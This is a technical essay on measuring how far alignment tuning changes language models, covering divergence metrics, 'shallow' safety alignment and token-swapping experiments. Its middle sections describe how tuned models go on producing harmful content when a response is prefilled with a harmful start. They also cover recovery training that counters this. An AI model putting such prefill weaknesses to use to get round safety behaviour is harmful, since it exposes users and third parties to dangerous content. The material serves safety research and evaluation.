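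The agent used most of its allowed divergence from the base model on the first few silent turns. After those, the base model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, the mean per token had to fall, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. They advise people who fine-tune language models to think in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token.

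### Adding 999 harmless prompts

Now suppose that only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, that the two models respond identically to the other 999, and that every response has 300 tokens. The models then disagree at one position in 300,000, so agreement rises to 99.9997%. The mean divergence falls to 0.0000097 nats per token, or 0.0029 nats per response. On the harmful prompt, the refusal rates are still 5% and 99%.

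Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In their proof, two models differ by 1 nat after one particular text and agree everywhere else. As that text becomes rarer, the expected total divergence shrinks towards zero, but the divergence at the worst position stays at 1 nat. Limiting the expected total therefore doesn't limit the worst case. In the invented example, the harmful prompt is the rare text.

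Software may also compute such small averages incorrectly. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves. In 16-bit arithmetic, with the default setting of a standard PyTorch function, the reported divergence of an 8-bit copy ranged from 0 to 58% of the true value, depending on the number of rows of data in each call. A reported mean of zero may therefore be a rounding error.

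### Full agreement, different behaviour

Top-rank agreement can also miss a change completely, as it did for version A in the tea example. Suppose the base model opens with "Sorry" 51% of the time and the tuned model 99.9% of the time. Both rank "Sorry" first, so agreement is 300/300. With greedy decoding, both models always refuse, so the agreement figure correctly reflects their behaviour. With sampling, the base model complies 49% of the time and the tuned model 0.1%. If a user sends the request ten times, the base model will almost certainly give at least one harmful answer, while the tuned model has only about a 1% chance of doing so.

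The divergence at the first token is now 0.67 nats. Real models also have positions where they agree on the top token but give it considerably different probabilities. *LightReasoner* (2025) compared a stronger and a weaker model on reasoning problems and found a mean divergence of 1.99 nats where their top tokens differed and 0.166 where they matched. In 10% of the matching cases, the divergence was above 0.4 nats. These models differed in ability, so that percentage could be quite different for a base model and its tuned version.

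Agreement is more informative when the difference between two models resembles random noise. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the mean total variation distance per token, with a median ratio of 1.05. If alignment tuning worked like compression, 99.7% agreement would suggest a mean distance of about 0.003. But developers tune a model to change particular tokens in particular situations, so we have no reason to expect the ratio to hold, and in the example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.999 it is zero.

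### When agreement does limit behaviour

Token comparisons can sometimes guarantee that two models behave alike. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, prove that the distance between two models' whole responses is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token:

$$\text{TV}\big(P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x), P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{tuned}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{TV}\big(P_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}), P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

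To see why, imagine linking the two models' random choices so that they write the same text for as long as possible. At each position, we can make them choose the same token except with a probability equal to the total variation distance there. The chance that their responses differ is therefore at most the sum of these distances. In the first invented example, the sum is 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, and the distance between whole responses is also 0.94.

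Suppose the expected sum for a harmful prompt is 0.02 and the tuned model refuses that prompt 99% of the time. The base model must then refuse at least 97% of the time, and the probability of any other behaviour can't differ by more than two percentage points. Over 300 tokens, a guarantee this strong requires a mean distance below 0.00007 per token. A mean of 0.01 adds up to 3, which rules nothing out, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

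KL divergence gives a similar guarantee through Pinsker's inequality, which Li and colleagues also use. The total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence for the whole response. This guarantees a distance below 0.02 only if $D$ is below 0.0008 nats. A divergence of 0.0001 nats at every token of a 4,096-token response adds up to 0.41 nats, and the inequality would then allow the two models' refusal rates to differ by as much as 45 percentage points.

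The guarantee applies only to the prompts that went into the sum. With 999 harmless prompts for every harmful one, the mean sum is 0.00094. This implies that the refusal rate over all prompts differs by less than 0.1 percentage points. The mean can't be used to judge the difference on the harmful prompt, which is 94 points, so a safety comparison needs a separate sum for harmful prompts.

The total also depends on which model wrote the text. Suppose tuning had also changed the token after "Sorry", so that the tuned model mentions a helpline with a probability of 0.99 and the base model with a probability of 0.05. This adds 2.91 nats whenever a response opens with "Sorry". The tuned model's responses do so 99% of the time, so the correct total rises by 2.88 nats. If researchers used the base model's responses instead, only 5% would open with "Sorry", and the same change would add only 0.15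 nats. The 2023 comparison used a single greedy response for each request. Such a response follows only one path, so it cannot show differences that come after an opening the tuned model writes only one time in ten.

### Why rare outputs need a different bound

A limit on total variation distance limits the difference between two probabilities, but not their ratio. Suppose the base model produces a harmful output once in 10,000 responses and the tuned model once in 1,000,000. The difference is 0.000099, so even a limit of 0.0001 on the distance between whole responses would allow it. If the models differ in no other way, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is also only about 0.000094 nats. Yet over 100 million responses, the base model would produce about 10,000 harmful outputs and the tuned model about 100.

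A limit on ratios would rule this out. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a particular copyrighted work. If no response is more than $2^k$ times as probable under the model as under the safe one, the same limit applies to any set of responses, however rare. With $k = 1$, a rate of one in a million could rise to at most two in a million. A limit on KL divergence gives a similar result only if the logarithm of the ratio is close to its average for nearly all responses. Even then, the bound includes an added term for the exceptions, and that term may be much larger than the rate of a rare output.

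A useful ratio limit would be hard to get from token predictions, because the ratios for individual tokens multiply over a response. If one model gives each token of a 300-token response a 1% higher probability than another does (for example, 0.505 instead of 0.5), the whole response becomes almost 20 times as probable. Tuning raised the refusal rate by about the same factor in the first invented example. Estimating the rates directly avoids this problem, but rare outputs may not appear in a sample of ordinary size.

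KL divergence does offer one protection that total variation distance lacks. Cohen and colleagues note that if an output is impossible for the base model, it remains impossible for any tuned model with a finite divergence from it. This probably helps little in practice, since language models give almost every output a nonzero probability.

### Is a one-token change shallow by definition?

One could reply that a change to one token in 300 is shallow whatever its consequences, and this is reasonable for two of the four claims. The first-tokens claim is true of the first invented example, because the whole change is at the first token. The small-change claim may be true too, since a short rule describes what the tuned model does, although a complete program would also have to recognise harmful requests. The style claim is false, because tuning changed whether the user gets harmful help. The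 example doesn't show whether the change would be easy to undo.

But the mean divergence did not show any of this. A different tuned model could refuse exactly as often as the base model and differ only slightly in wording. Suppose that at every position, both models choose between two interchangeable words, and tuning raises the probability of one from 0.52 to 0.59. The divergence is about 0.0099 nats at each token, so the mean is almost the same as in the refusal example, and top-rank agreement is 100%. Here the style claim is true, but the first-tokens claim is false because the change continues to the last token.

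The change in wording is not negligible either. The preferred word would appear about 156 times in a base model response and 177 times in a tuned model response. This count alone would be enough to identify the model correctly nearly nine times in ten. Agreement above 99% and a mean divergence of about 0.01 nats are not enough to tell whether tuning changed the refusals or the wording.

Mean total variation distance does separate the two cases, but it makes the refusal change look smaller. It is 0.003 for the refusal change and 0.07 for the wording change. Felicio found a milder effect of the same kind in compressed models. On maths problems, where a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence, the same mean KL divergence came with fewer changed top tokens than in ordinary text.

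### What to report in place of a mean

The table gives several KL figures, in nats, for the refusal change and the wording change.

| Figure | Refusals, harmful prompts only | Refusals, 1 prompt in 1,000 harmful | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per token | 0.0097 | 0.0000097 | 0.0099 |
| Mean total per response | 2.91 | 0.0029 | 2.97 |
| 99.9th percentile of tokens | 2.91 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Largest at any token | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0.0099 |

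The total per response is the best single figure for how far apart two models' responses are, but one large change can produce the same total as 300 small ones. The maximum distinguishes the two cases. Modular's *logit comparison*, a documentation page for software that runs language models, likewise advises engineers that a high maximum with a low average points to a single position, while high values of both point to a systematic difference.

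A high percentile is less sensitive than the maximum to a single odd token. *ApexQuant* (2026) reports the 99.9th percentile for compressed models, and in one case it was 0.79 nats while the mean was 0.035. The two figures mostly ranked the leading compression methods in the same order, so the percentile may add little when changes are spread widely. The percentile also has to be high enough to catch rare changes. A change at one token in 300 appears at the 99.9th percentile but not at the 99th, and once harmless prompts dilute it, it disappears from the 99.9th too.

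A large divergence at a token is not always important. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched for the positions where two models disagreed most, relative to how uncertain they were, and sampled short continuations from both. Most of the differences were minor, such as whether to use a Markdown heading. The position with the largest divergence is therefore a good place to start, but researchers still need to find out how each choice affects what follows, for instance by swapping tokens between the models.

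Results for each type of prompt matter most for safety, because an average over all prompts can hide a large difference on one type. Researchers can also separate the tokens within a response. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports one mean divergence for names and other details that a check found to be factually supported, and another for those it did not. It measures divergence from whichever model wrote the text, which is consistent with the chain rule.

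Finally, none of these figures measures whether a change was an improvement. If tuning had lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 5% instead of raising it, top-rank agreement would still be 299/300 and the total variation distance would still be 0.94. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the number of test answers that differ between two models from the share of those differences that are improvements. Two models could differ on 40 of 100 questions and still get the same score, if 20 answers got better and 20 got worse. For refusals, the simplest remedy is to report how often each model refuses each type of prompt.

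## Harmful requests: where in a response the models part

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) claims that safety tuning changes little beyond the first few tokens. Unlike the 2023 comparison of Llama 2, its main experiments used only harmful requests and tested the models' behavior as well as their predictions.

They compared Llama 2 7B and Google's open model Gemma 7B with their tuned versions. The requests came from a test set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful. The tuned models' refusals were very uniform. Llama 2 Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

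### Divergence along a harmful answer

For each of the 330 requests, Qi and colleagues obtained a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model and the tuned model the request and the answer up to that point, and computed the KL divergence of the tuned model's next-token distribution from the base model's. In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

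This is more informative than an average over ordinary replies because of the text used. In the 2023 comparison, the tuned model wrote the prefix. Here the prefix is a harmful answer, and a safe model should break off and decline at every position. If the two models hardly differ at the fortieth token, the tuned model would continue from there much as the base model would. Replies about daily life or science can't show this, because safe and unsafe models need not differ on those subjects.

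However, these figures do not add up to the divergence between whole responses, because the chain rule requires text from the tuned model, and Llama 2 Chat would almost never write forty tokens of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case, much like the invented example, in which tuning makes the first token of a harmful answer impossible and changes nothing after it. The model then never gives that answer in ordinary use, but it has no protection after the first token.

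### Base models that begin with a refusal

If the opening matters most, a base model should become safer when its response starts with a refusal. Qi and colleagues supplied several refusal phrases and let the base models continue from them. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Supplied opening | Llama 2 base | Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
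| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the tuned Llama 2 gave no harmful responses and the tuned Gemma gave them 2.1% of the time. Supplying the base models with a five-word opening therefore closed 97% of the gap between the two Llama models and made the Gemma base model slightly safer than the tuned one. Qi and colleagues find this unsurprising, since people who write that they cannot do something rarely go on to do it, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text.

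This is good evidence that the later tokens of a refusal need no tuning. It doesn't show that the base model can distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer, because every request in the test was harmful and a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The researchers selected when to supply an apology, which a tuned model has to do without their help.

In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested the base model Olmo 3 7B on 200 unsafe requests as well as 250 safe ones with similar wording, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They sampled eight responses to each request, and an automatic judge labelled refusals and harmful content separately.

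| Supplied opening | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning opening | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

With the apology, the model refused almost everything, including most of the safe requests. The reasoning opening is a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Wang and colleagues had found it while looking for openings that improved the model's maths, and it raised accuracy on one maths test from 42% to 78%. It leads the model to reason about the request before answering. In one case, the model described a request for help with a massacre as "a serious and illegal question" and refused. Overall, the model refused many more of the unsafe requests with this opening than with none, and slightly fewer of the safe ones.

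A few tokens can determine whether a base model refuses and which requests it refuses. This supports the idea that the opening of a response steers the rest. It is also a reason to doubt that refusing is only a matter of style, because the apology reproduced how a tuned model words its refusals but not how it selects which requests to refuse.

The reasoning opening seems to work because of Olmo 3's training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the later phase of its pretraining. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation for maths by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retraining the model. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They did not repeat the test for refusals. The safety benefit of the reasoning opening also did not carry over to two Qwen3 base models.

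Olmo 3 is also a base model only in a loose sense, because its training data includes documents with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This may help explain why it refuses more than half of the unsafe requests without being given any opening words. Llama 2's training data probably contained much less of this text, and its base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests in the 2024 test.

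### Recovering from a bad start

Qi and colleagues also found that the tuned models often failed to recover when a response had already begun harmfully. Llama 2 Chat gave a harmful response in 42% to 57% of cases across four versions of the test, but in none when it wrote the whole response itself. We would expect this from the low divergence late in a harmful answer.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 Chat to recover after starting a harmful answer, using 256 examples that each contained a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training draws, the refusal came straight away, as usual, and in the rest it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, an abrupt switch that no human writer would produce. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary requests with the answers it already gave.

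After this training, the failure rate was only 3% to 5%. Helpfulness fell only slightly. An automatic judge rated the model's replies better than those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The model also diverged considerably more from the base model at later positions in the harmful answers.

That rise helps address the doubt that the two models' predictions converged in the 2023 data only because longer text is easier to predict. In the 2024 experiment, divergence later in the response rose even though the text and the base model stayed the same. Predictable text therefore cannot explain why that divergence was low before, and the original tuning must have changed those later predictions little.

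The experiment also shows that one of the four claims can be false while another holds. About 256 training examples were enough to make the first-tokens claim false of this model, so a change can affect tokens deep into a response and still take little training.

Even for the original Llama 2 Chat, a strict version of the first-tokens claim is probably too strong. The model avoided a harmful response in roughly half of the cases that began badly. The base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests without a bad start, and would presumably have given more with one. If so, tuning changed the later predictions, though not enough to prevent harmful responses reliably.

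### How much weight the 2024 results can bear

The position measurements cover two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and the recovery training covers only one. Qi and colleagues chose these families because, among open models, their safety tuning was closest to what leading companies then used. They had to add the recovery examples to a model that Meta had already tuned, since Meta had not published its full training process. We don't know whether the same examples would work as well if developers included them from the start.

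All the harm rates depend on GPT-4's judgement, and later work suggests some caution about relying on it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, compared the verdicts of six automatic judges on 3,738 conversations and found only moderate correlations between them. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), human annotators agreed with a different automatic judge on 89% of a model's outputs before safety training and 99% after it. However, the annotators labelled all the outputs after training as safe, which makes agreement easier.

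Errors of this size could not account for the whole fall from 68.6% to 2.1%, but they could matter for smaller differences, such as the one between "I apologize" and "I am unable".

The divergence figures also fail to distinguish safety from style. A tuned model that always used bullet points would diverge from its base model throughout a harmful answer without being any safer. A divergence curve alone therefore could not show that the recovery-trained model was safer, but the behavioural test did, because the model's failure rate fell as its later divergence rose.

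### Why training might change only the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that nothing in ordinary safety training pushes its effects deeper into the response. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example refusals, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer before declining. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises what would follow.

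A 2026 paper, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offers a further explanation based on how models learn. It argues that even when an example contains a full refusal, the model has little to learn from the later tokens, because the base model already predicts them. The formal version assumes that for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ in each training response after which the base model is almost certain of every next token:

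$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ is the response, which may be a refusal or a harmful answer.

In supervised fine-tuning, each training step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to one minus its current probability. If a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a refusal and gives a later word 0.99, the push is 0.95 for "Sorry" and 0.01 for the later word. The paper generalizes this by bounding the gradient of the next-token probabilities, which is how strongly they respond to a small change in the model's parameters. At positions after $t_c$, this gradient is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the scores.

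The first training step therefore changes the later predictions very little. They remain almost certain, so the second step also changes them very little, and the proof repeats this argument for a fixed number of steps. The same reasoning covers direct preference optimisation, which also lowers the probability of the harmful answer, because the base model's predictions of that answer's later tokens are assumed to be almost certain too.

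The conditions limit how much the theorem can explain:

- It covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Llama 2 Chat had also been through reinforcement learning.
- It limits the size of each step according to the number of steps, which puts a ceiling on how far the parameters can move in total. Longer or more forceful training could exceed it.
- It takes for granted that training succeeds in changing the first tokens, and explains only why the later ones stay the same.

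The assumption of near-certainty is the least realistic part of the theorem. The paper measured next-token probabilities for the base models Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. The paper says this supports a "soft" version of the assumption, since open-ended text allows many wordings. But at a probability of 0.5, the push is 0.5, about half as strong as for "Sorry" in the example above. Over a few hundred tokens, that leaves a great deal for training to change, even if much of it is wording. I think the account plausibly explains a tendency, but the theorem describes a more extreme situation than the one in real models.

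There is also evidence that an early peak in divergence can arise without any training. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of a small Qwen3 model with identical parameters, one with safety instructions in its prompt and one without. The divergence between the two, measured on the uninstructed copy's responses to 500 harmful requests, peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after position 30.

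Learning dynamics can't explain this difference, because the copies had the same training. A simpler explanation is that the choice between refusing and complying shows at the start of a response. After several tokens of a compliant answer, even the instructed copy tends to continue it. The early peak in tuned models may therefore be due as much to how language models continue text as to how training distributes its changes.

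Fu and colleagues also looked at which tokens diverged most. Some were openings that usually lead to compliance, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly". Others were formatting marks, such as "Title" and the double asterisk that produces bold type. These stood out even after allowing for their position. A title may be the start of harmful content or only a difference in layout, so even an early peak in divergence on harmful requests can partly reflect style.

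### Safety training that changes later tokens

Some models trained in 2026 differ from their predecessors well beyond the opening of a response. Sun and colleagues trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, to look for harmful intent in that reasoning. The models had 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The training rewarded them for identifying the risk, avoiding harmful content in both reasoning and answer, keeping the two consistent, and offering useful advice.

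They then measured the KL divergence of the safety-trained model from the original reasoning model at each position. It stayed high across positions on safety data but very low on general data. After safety training, a 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 98.4% of one set of adversarial requests, up from 53.2%. The original model had already learned to reason and answer questions, so the figures reflect the effect of an added round of safety training rather than of all tuning.

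The low divergence on general data makes an overall change of style unlikely, but the model may have acquired a style it uses only for harmful requests. Its safety training began with 100 examples of a fixed pattern, in which the model assesses the request, identifies and justifies the concern, refuses, and redirects the user. A model that follows this pattern will differ from one that doesn't for as long as the pattern lasts, even if some parts of it don't help with safety. The low divergence on general data is partly by design, since Sun and colleagues trained on maths and coding problems at the same time and adjusted the safety updates to avoid harming performance on them.

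This is a real version of the invented example with 999 harmless prompts. Someone who compared the two models only on general data would conclude that the training had changed almost nothing.

Ma and colleagues based their design on the early decision. Their model writes a line about the user's intent, then a line with its decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. They compared three versions of the model: one trained with reinforcement learning to make the right decision, one given only the instructions for this format, and the ordinary chat model with neither.

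The divergence between the trained version and the version that was only instructed was spread over the positions where the assessment usually appears. It peaked near the usual position of the decision and then faded. Both versions differed sharply from the ordinary chat model at the first token and remained different throughout.

The safety results show why lasting divergence is poor evidence of deeper safety. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe replies across five tests was 59.9% with the ordinary chat model. The format instructions raised it to 60.5% or 66.3%, depending on their wording, and training then raised it to between 90% and 93%. Training improved safety far more, even though the difference it produced faded while the one produced by the instructions lasted for the whole response.

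The position of the peak is less certain than it looks. All three versions received text written by the ordinary chat model, and that text contains no assessment or decision. The "decision" position in the graph is where the trained model puts its decision in its own responses. Measuring the divergence on those responses would be a more direct test.

The behavioural tests are more convincing. When the researchers set the decision to "refuse", even the version with only instructions gave a safe reply in all 104 test conversations, much as the base models in 2024 became safer after a refusal phrase. A version trained without the decision line was less safe than the full model on every test. A few tokens still largely determine what the response does, but in this design those tokens come after an assessment, so a comparison of only the first five or ten tokens could miss them.

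## Reasoning models: swapping a few tokens between base and tuned model

If tuning changes only a few tokens in a response, researchers can test how much those tokens matter by swapping them. They let the base model write a response, replace some of its tokens with the tuned model's choices, and see whether the base model begins to perform like the tuned one. Then they do the reverse. *Sparse but Critical*, a March 2026 study by the Qwen Pilot team at Alibaba, did this with models trained on maths problems. It is the most direct test so far of whether the few tokens that differ account for the effect of tuning.

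### Training on answers that a program can check

These models learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and a program checks the final answers. If $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training uses the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

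If 4 of 16 responses are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. Every token in a response gets the same score, so the reward doesn't show which tokens mattered.

The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. One used SimpleRL, which keeps the model fairly close to the base model. The other used DAPO, which drops the usual penalty for moving away from the base model and lets each update raise a token's probability by more. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 32 responses to each, the base model was right 8% of the time, the SimpleRL model 26% and the DAPO model 45%.

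This training rewarded correct maths, so it didn't teach the model to refuse requests or, at least directly, to adopt an assistant's manner. It is only one of the stages that produce a typical assistant.

### A divergence with an upper limit

The team had the tuned models write responses and compared both models' predictions at every position. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two:

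$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_{\text{base}}\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{base}} + P_{\text{tuned}})$$

Neither model can give a token more than twice the probability that $M$ gives it, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. This limit prevents a few extreme positions from dominating an average. At the first token of the invented refusal example, the KL divergence is 2.91 nats, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.57. The measure is also symmetric, and it still works when one model gives a token zero probability.

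Zero probabilities were common in this study because the software sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the distribution. The team calculated most divergences after discarding the other tokens, which can hide a change completely. If tuning raises a token's probability from 0.75 to 0.999, both models will always write that token under these settings, and the divergence is zero. With ordinary sampling, the base model would write something else a quarter of the time. The team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and found the same general pattern.

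More than 98% of positions had near-zero divergence with SimpleRL, and more than 83% with DAPO. On average, divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. But individual responses had peaks throughout, so the changes were not limited to the first few tokens.

### Swapping in both directions

To add tuned tokens to the base model's writing, the team followed this procedure:

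1. Give both models the problem and everything written so far.
2. Calculate the divergence between their next-token distributions.
3. If it is above a fixed threshold, sample the next token from the tuned model. Otherwise, sample it from the base model.
4. After a set number of swaps, let the base model finish the response alone.

The last step limits the number of swaps, and the team raised that limit to see how accuracy changed. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the threshold was 0.03 nats. That is fairly sensitive, since the shift from the base model to version A in the tea example has a divergence of 0.08 nats, or 0.21 after the same truncation.

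In the reverse test, the tuned model wrote the response and the base model supplied tokens at the positions above the threshold. The table shows how many swaps it took to roughly match the other model's accuracy, leaving out those that produced the same token. With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, for example, the tuned model supplied about 75 tokens per response, of which 38 changed the text.

| Test and training | Tokens inserted | Changed per response | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
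|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Tuned into base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base into tuned | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Tuned into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base into tuned | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Tuned into base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base into tuned | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
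| AIME 2025, DAPO | Tuned into base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base into tuned | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

SimpleRL tripled accuracy while leaving 98% of positions almost unchanged, a gain that the 98% figure alone would give little reason to expect. Swapping about 38 tokens per response was enough to produce the gain, and swapping about 29 was enough to remove it. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain came from many small contributions rather than a single decisive token common to all responses.

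The design guarantees part of the first result, but not that so few swaps would be needed. With a threshold of zero, the tuned model would supply the token at every position where the two models' predictions differed, so the mixture would be identical to the tuned model. For a threshold on KL divergence, the team also uses the chain rule to prove that the mixture's total divergence from the tuned model is at most the threshold multiplied by the expected number of positions without a swap. But with a threshold of 0.03 nats and 1,000 such positions, this limit is 30 nats, which is far too high to guarantee similar accuracy, so only the experiment could show that the remaining differences were harmless.

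When the team inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions instead, accuracy improved much more slowly for the same number of swaps.

The reverse result is a little harder to interpret. Most of the base model's substitutes were reasonable in context, and many would have seemed interchangeable with the original tokens to a human reader. The substitutes may have removed good decisions, or interfered with the tuned model by giving it text unlike its own. A control that inserted equally unusual but harmless tokens could help separate these explanations. The forward result doesn't have this problem, because interference is unlikely to make the base model better at maths.

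On either explanation, how a token looks is a poor guide to how much it matters. Lin and colleagues called most shifted tokens in Llama 2 stylistic based on the words themselves. But in the maths experiments, words that looked just as innocuous changed whether the answer was right.

### Swapping only where the top-ranked tokens differ

An October 2026 follow-up used top-rank agreement to decide where to swap tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems (2022 to 2025) from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write, but used the tuned model's first choice wherever the two models ranked different tokens first.

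This happened at about 4% of positions, and the models agreed on the top token at the other 96%. The swaps raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from training. Still, the mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 tokens from the tuned model. They were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own responses, because the tuned model's tokens influenced everything the base model wrote after them.

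Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of this gain came from the first word, which was "Alright" in every mixed response. When they made the base model begin with "Alright" and gave it no other help, its accuracy rose to 13.2%. That rise was about a third of the gain, and the later tokens added another 5.2 percentage points.

Openings can matter more in other models. On a maths test, the two-token reasoning opening that Wang and colleagues found for Olmo 3 alone brought the base model level with its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. The word's position also mattered. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to around 70%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B.

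"Wait" is another word that seems characteristic of trained reasoning models. The tuned Qwen3-4B wrote it about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into the base model's responses, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The rule reproduced the word but not what the tuned model had learned about when to stop and check. This is evidence that words like "Wait" are not just style, although they look like it.

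### Supervised tuning shifts more tokens

High agreement seems to result partly from reinforcement learning. The Qwen Pilot team also trained Qwen2.5-32B by supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 example responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This produced many more positions with high divergence than DAPO did, and divergence stayed higher throughout the response. At the positions that changed, the supervised model more often preferred tokens that the base model had ranked low.

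Reinforcement learning also changed the parameters less than supervised tuning did. The change was measured as the sum of the absolute changes in a model's parameters, divided by the combined size of the parameters before and after training. With the same amount of data and the same number of training steps, this ratio was 0.0014 for reinforcement learning and 0.0035 for supervised tuning. For a smaller Qwen model, the ratios were 0.0014 and 0.0094, respectively.

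These results agree with *The Imitation Game*, which used the rank method and found that reinforcement learning left more tokens unshifted than supervised tuning. The source of the training text probably explains much of the difference. The supervised model had to imitate another model's wording as well as its reasoning, so some of its extra divergence may have nothing to do with solving problems.

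Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning can also produce disagreements that don't become rarer as a response goes on. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* examined responses by a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. An ordinary chat model with 1.5 billion parameters disagreed with the reasoning model's top choice at about 20% of positions after the opening and about 30% later on. Most disagreements occurred at the beginnings of sentences, where the reasoning model wrote words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

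The two models differed greatly in size, but that alone does not seem to explain the result, because a small model with similar reasoning training disagreed much less. So the decline in divergence that Lin and colleagues found in chat models does not occur in all tuned models.

### Does tuning select abilities the base model already has?

The swaps also give some support to a claim close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The Qwen Pilot team checked how the base model ranked the tuned model's first choice at positions where divergence was above 0.1 nats. That choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time with SimpleRL and more than 80% with DAPO. Even with DAPO, only about 5% of these first choices had a base probability below 0.01. The team concludes that this kind of training mostly selects from options that were already plausible under the base model.

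At around 30% of the same positions, the base model had already ranked the token first, so top-rank agreement would miss the change.

A series of plausible choices can still add up to a very improbable response. Suppose the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability of 0.3 at each of 38 positions. It would make all 38 choices only about once in 10²⁰ responses. The base model can also reach the right answer by other routes, so this isn't an estimate of its accuracy. But even if every token in a solution was among the base model's top three, we can't infer that it could already solve the problem.

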